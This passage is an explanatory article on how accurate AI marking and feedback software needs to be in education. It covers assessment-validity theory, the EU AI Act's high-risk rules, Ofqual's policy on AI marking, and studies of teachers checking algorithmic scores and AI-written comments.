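2. Generalisation: she would get similar questions wrong too.
3. Extrapolation: she would also struggle with this algebra outside quizzes, for example when she rearranges a formula in physics.
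4. Decision: she would learn more in the slower class.

Kane asks for only modest support when a claim is modest. A hint about what the 3 multiplies depends on little beyond the first step, so software that marks 95% of answers correctly may be accurate enough. Moving the student to another class would be unjustified even with perfect marking, because one answer is weak evidence for the second and third steps.

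Paul Newton, an English assessment researcher, objected to the labels themselves in 2007. He argued that "summative" describes a judgement that sums up what a student can do, while "formative" describes a use of a judgement. A teacher can make a summative judgement and use it formatively, so the two words aren't opposites. Newton preferred to name the particular use, such as placement or selection. Allen and Evans, who want reasonable accuracy wherever an assessment leads to a decision, also avoid the two labels. Bennett keeps them, but his conditions for tolerating error, that it does little harm and can be reversed, don't depend on them, and a practice quiz can fail both.

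The labels do save time. A teacher who sets three quizzes a week can't write out an argument for each, so "it's only formative" is a fair shorthand as long as nobody uses the scores for anything else. Someone who accepts the third view can tell which uses need more accuracy than others, but still has to decide how much is enough.

### How practice results come to count

Many courses count homework towards the final grade, partly to make sure that students do it. If homework carries 20% of the grade and the software rejects 5% of correct answers, a student who answers everything correctly loses, on average, one percentage point from her course grade. She can't make up the loss through false acceptances, because she has no wrong answers. A weaker student may gain as much from false acceptances as she loses from false rejections.

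Adaptive software chooses each student's next exercise from her earlier answers. Suppose it moves a student on after three accepted answers in a row, and again rejects 5% of correct answers at random. A student who has mastered the topic has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of not moving on after her first three answers. She loses a few minutes before further correct answers move her on. If the software instead always rejects a valid form she uses, such as 12 + 3x, she may never move on without help.

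Wrongly accepting an answer is harder to repair than wrongly rejecting one. If the software accepts a misconception three times and moves the student on, it stops asking her about the topic, so it collects no more evidence that could expose the mistake. The misconception may come up again a few units later, when it will look like trouble with a new topic.

Schools also use quiz scores to sort pupils into sets by attainment and to choose who gets extra help. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a teacher who set a quiz purely for practice still has the scores when she needs to put sixty pupils in order. The teacher in Coe's example wasted one lesson by reteaching the wrong pupils, but a pupil can be in the wrong set for a year. In England, the set can also limit the pupil's exam grade. GCSE mathematics has two tiers, and a pupil who takes the foundation tier can get no higher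 than grade 5, on a scale that goes up to 9. If the lower set covers only foundation content, a pupil placed there by mistake in October may have missed too much by spring to switch to the higher tier.

### A draft comment, a homework mark and a placement

The table applies the questions about use, repair and notice to three results that the same software might produce.

| Result | What people do with it | Can they undo a mistake? | Would anyone notice it? |
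|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft essay | The student revises the draft | Easily, until she hands the essay in, unless the comment taught her a false rule | Seldom, if she is unsure of the point herself |
| Mark on a homework worth 2% of the course | The instructor adds it to her total | Yes, by changing the mark | Often if she lost marks, seldom if she gained them |
| Placement by adaptive software | The software skips or repeats lessons | Yes, if it later tests her again on what she skipped | Seldom, because she never sees the skipped lessons |

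Only the homework mark is summative in the usual sense, and mistakes in it are probably the easiest to tolerate. One wrongly rejected answer loses the student a fraction of 2%, and she has a reason to complain. The harm from a wrong draft comment varies more. If it makes her change one correct phrase, the harm may end with that essay, but if it teaches her a false rule about articles, she may apply it in every essay she writes afterwards. The placement deserves the most care. A developer who can't make the marking more accurate could still have the software ask more questions before it decides, and retest skipped topics a month later.

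The answers can conflict, and there is no agreed way to combine them. A minor mistake that nobody notices and the software repeats every week may do more harm than a serious one that somebody catches the same day.

### The European Union's AI Act

European Union lawmakers have come closer to this view than to the common one. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include software intended to evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" of people in education or training. Software that marks a final exam and software that picks a student's next exercise from her quiz answers therefore belong to the same category. Separate entries cover software for deciding admissions and for assessing what level of education a person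 will receive.

The lawmakers' reason, given in Recital 56 on the European Commission's website, is that such systems may determine the course of someone's education and career. This applies more obviously to admissions than to a hint on a draft. Under the Act, a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. The European Commission's help desk for the Act gives the example of software that indexes and translates admission files. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and adaptive software that keeps a running estimate of each student's ability may well count as profiling.

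The Act is less clear about software that comments on a draft without scoring it. A grammar checker used outside any school or course is probably not on the list. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on evaluating learning outcomes.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for high-risk systems, but providers must reach a level "appropriate" to the system's purpose and declare it in the instructions for use. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and stay aware of the temptation to rely too much on its output.

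Schools and developers don't have to comply with any of this yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

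### What England's exam regulator allows

Ofqual's rules are narrower, because they concern only work that counts towards a regulated qualification. In September 2023 it told all exam boards and other awarding organisations that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI marking could be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency. The ban doesn't cover programs that apply a marking grid set by human experts and can't adapt beyond it, because these don't count as AI.

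The ban also applies when a school or college marks the work itself, as the awarding body Gateway Qualifications explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*. Commentary in FE News interprets Ofqual's position as allowing AI feedback where the stakes are low. On that reading, a teacher may let software comment on a practice essay but may not rely on it alone to mark a similar essay that counts towards the qualification.

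Ofqual's thinking on high-stakes marking resembles Kane's. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the regulator, Joanna Williamson (2026) argues that the evidence required should rise with the stakes and with the AI's influence on the final result, so an AI that only checks human markers needs less evidence than one that marks alone. She also holds that the evidence has to come from the particular qualification, its candidates and its question types. Language models may give the same answer different marks on different occasions, which a simpler program would not do.

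Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 and said in its announcement that its regulatory approach was unchanged. BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reposted the announcement as *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

Ofqual's concerns about AI marking are partly about whether mistakes could be corrected. *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (Heart, 2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI wasn't ready to mark GCSEs and A levels, and that appeals would be complex and difficult if it were the main marker. A student who appeals today can ask what a human examiner saw in her answer, but nobody can reliably reconstruct why a large language model gave it a particular mark.

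Companies and exam bodies that want faster adoption compare AI with existing marking. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the trade body the e-Assessment Association, argues that AI should never be judged by whether it is perfect, since human markers get tired and their standards drift. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and passed the cases it was less confident about to people. Plain agreement is a crude measure, but Texas uses a similar design to mark its state tests.

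### Whether a teacher's check catches the mistakes

The rules in both places rely on a person to catch the software's errors. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou describes the usual reassurance as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". She and two colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece, described in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026).

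Each teacher saw one student's exercise in her own subject, with five answers and a list showing which were right. The exercise already had a score of 5 out of 10, and the teacher had to enter the score she thought it deserved. For half of the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair score was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, one answer was right, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithm.

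They then measured how far each teacher's score was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 marks off.

| Suggested score | Fair score | Average distance from the fair score, "colleague" label | Average distance, "algorithm" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an algorithm had given it. The raw difference was 0.20 marks. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and background, it was 0.30 marks (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the basis for their headline figure of 22%.

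When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores.

The label matters less than how much error teachers left in place under either label. When the suggested score was 3 marks too harsh, teachers' scores were still wrong by about half that amount on average, and when it was 3 marks too lenient, by about 60%. Some of that may be deliberate, because a teacher might give a weak pupil a few marks for effort. Even so, these teachers had the right answers already ticked off, whereas a teacher who reviews a real essay has to find the errors first.

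The larger remaining error was leniency. If teachers treat practice marks the same way, their checks will be weakest at catching wrong answers marked as correct, the error Li and colleagues would reduce first.

Deference to the algorithm's harsh scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their own technological skills highly. The label's effect was small and not significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that schools can solve the problem by having their keenest AI users check the scores.

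Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how able and responsible teachers thought the algorithm was. This explanation is less well supported than the main result. Teachers answered the questions about ability and responsibility after grading, and they rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. They were also somewhat reluctant to let AI grade, with an average willingness of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5.

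The experiment was also artificial. The scores did not affect real pupils, each teacher judged only one exercise, and the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. Teachers with a lot of marking might rely on the software more because they are tired, or less because they know their pupils. The teachers in the experiment checked a score rather than a comment, and Goulas and colleagues leave feedback to later research.

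### Teachers who trusted the comments more than the scores

Teachers in a small American pilot were more willing to use AI for comments than for marks. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried the Colleague AI platform with their own classes, mostly in high school. The teachers set 58 assessments and received 936 pieces of student work. The platform wrote comments and proposed scores, and teachers could review both.

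The resubmission setting decided whether an assessment was formative or summative. If the teacher allowed resubmission, students could read the AI's comments and try again. Otherwise, the same software helped the teacher grade the same task. On average, only 8.7% of students submitted work more than once, though this figure includes assessments where the teacher may not have allowed resubmission.

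Teachers complained mainly about the scores. The software took off points for things that weren't in the marking scheme. In a marine biology class, it marked some students out of 20 on an assessment that the teacher had set out of 10, but the teacher found its comments "fairly accurate". Several teachers treated the comments as a first draft that they could edit. Students in an English class asked their teacher why the comments were so positive when the score was so low.

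The comments may not have been more accurate than the scores. A mark out of 20 on a ten-point assignment is obviously wrong, but a teacher has to reread the student's work to find a misleading comment. In a survey that 13 of the 19 teachers returned, 57% called the AI's feedback clear and actionable, 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18% (about two people) called it incorrect or misleading. All 19 teachers were volunteers, and Tian and colleagues didn't check the comments themselves.

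Despite this distrust, the software graded 92% of the submitted work in the median classroom. Either teachers or students could start the grading, and teachers reported that they kept the final decision. Some students wanted to keep feedback for practice separate from grading. When one science teacher asked a class whether the AI could grade all their work, they all said no, because they wanted their teacher to read it and see their jokes. They did like the idea of using the AI to check their work before they handed it in.
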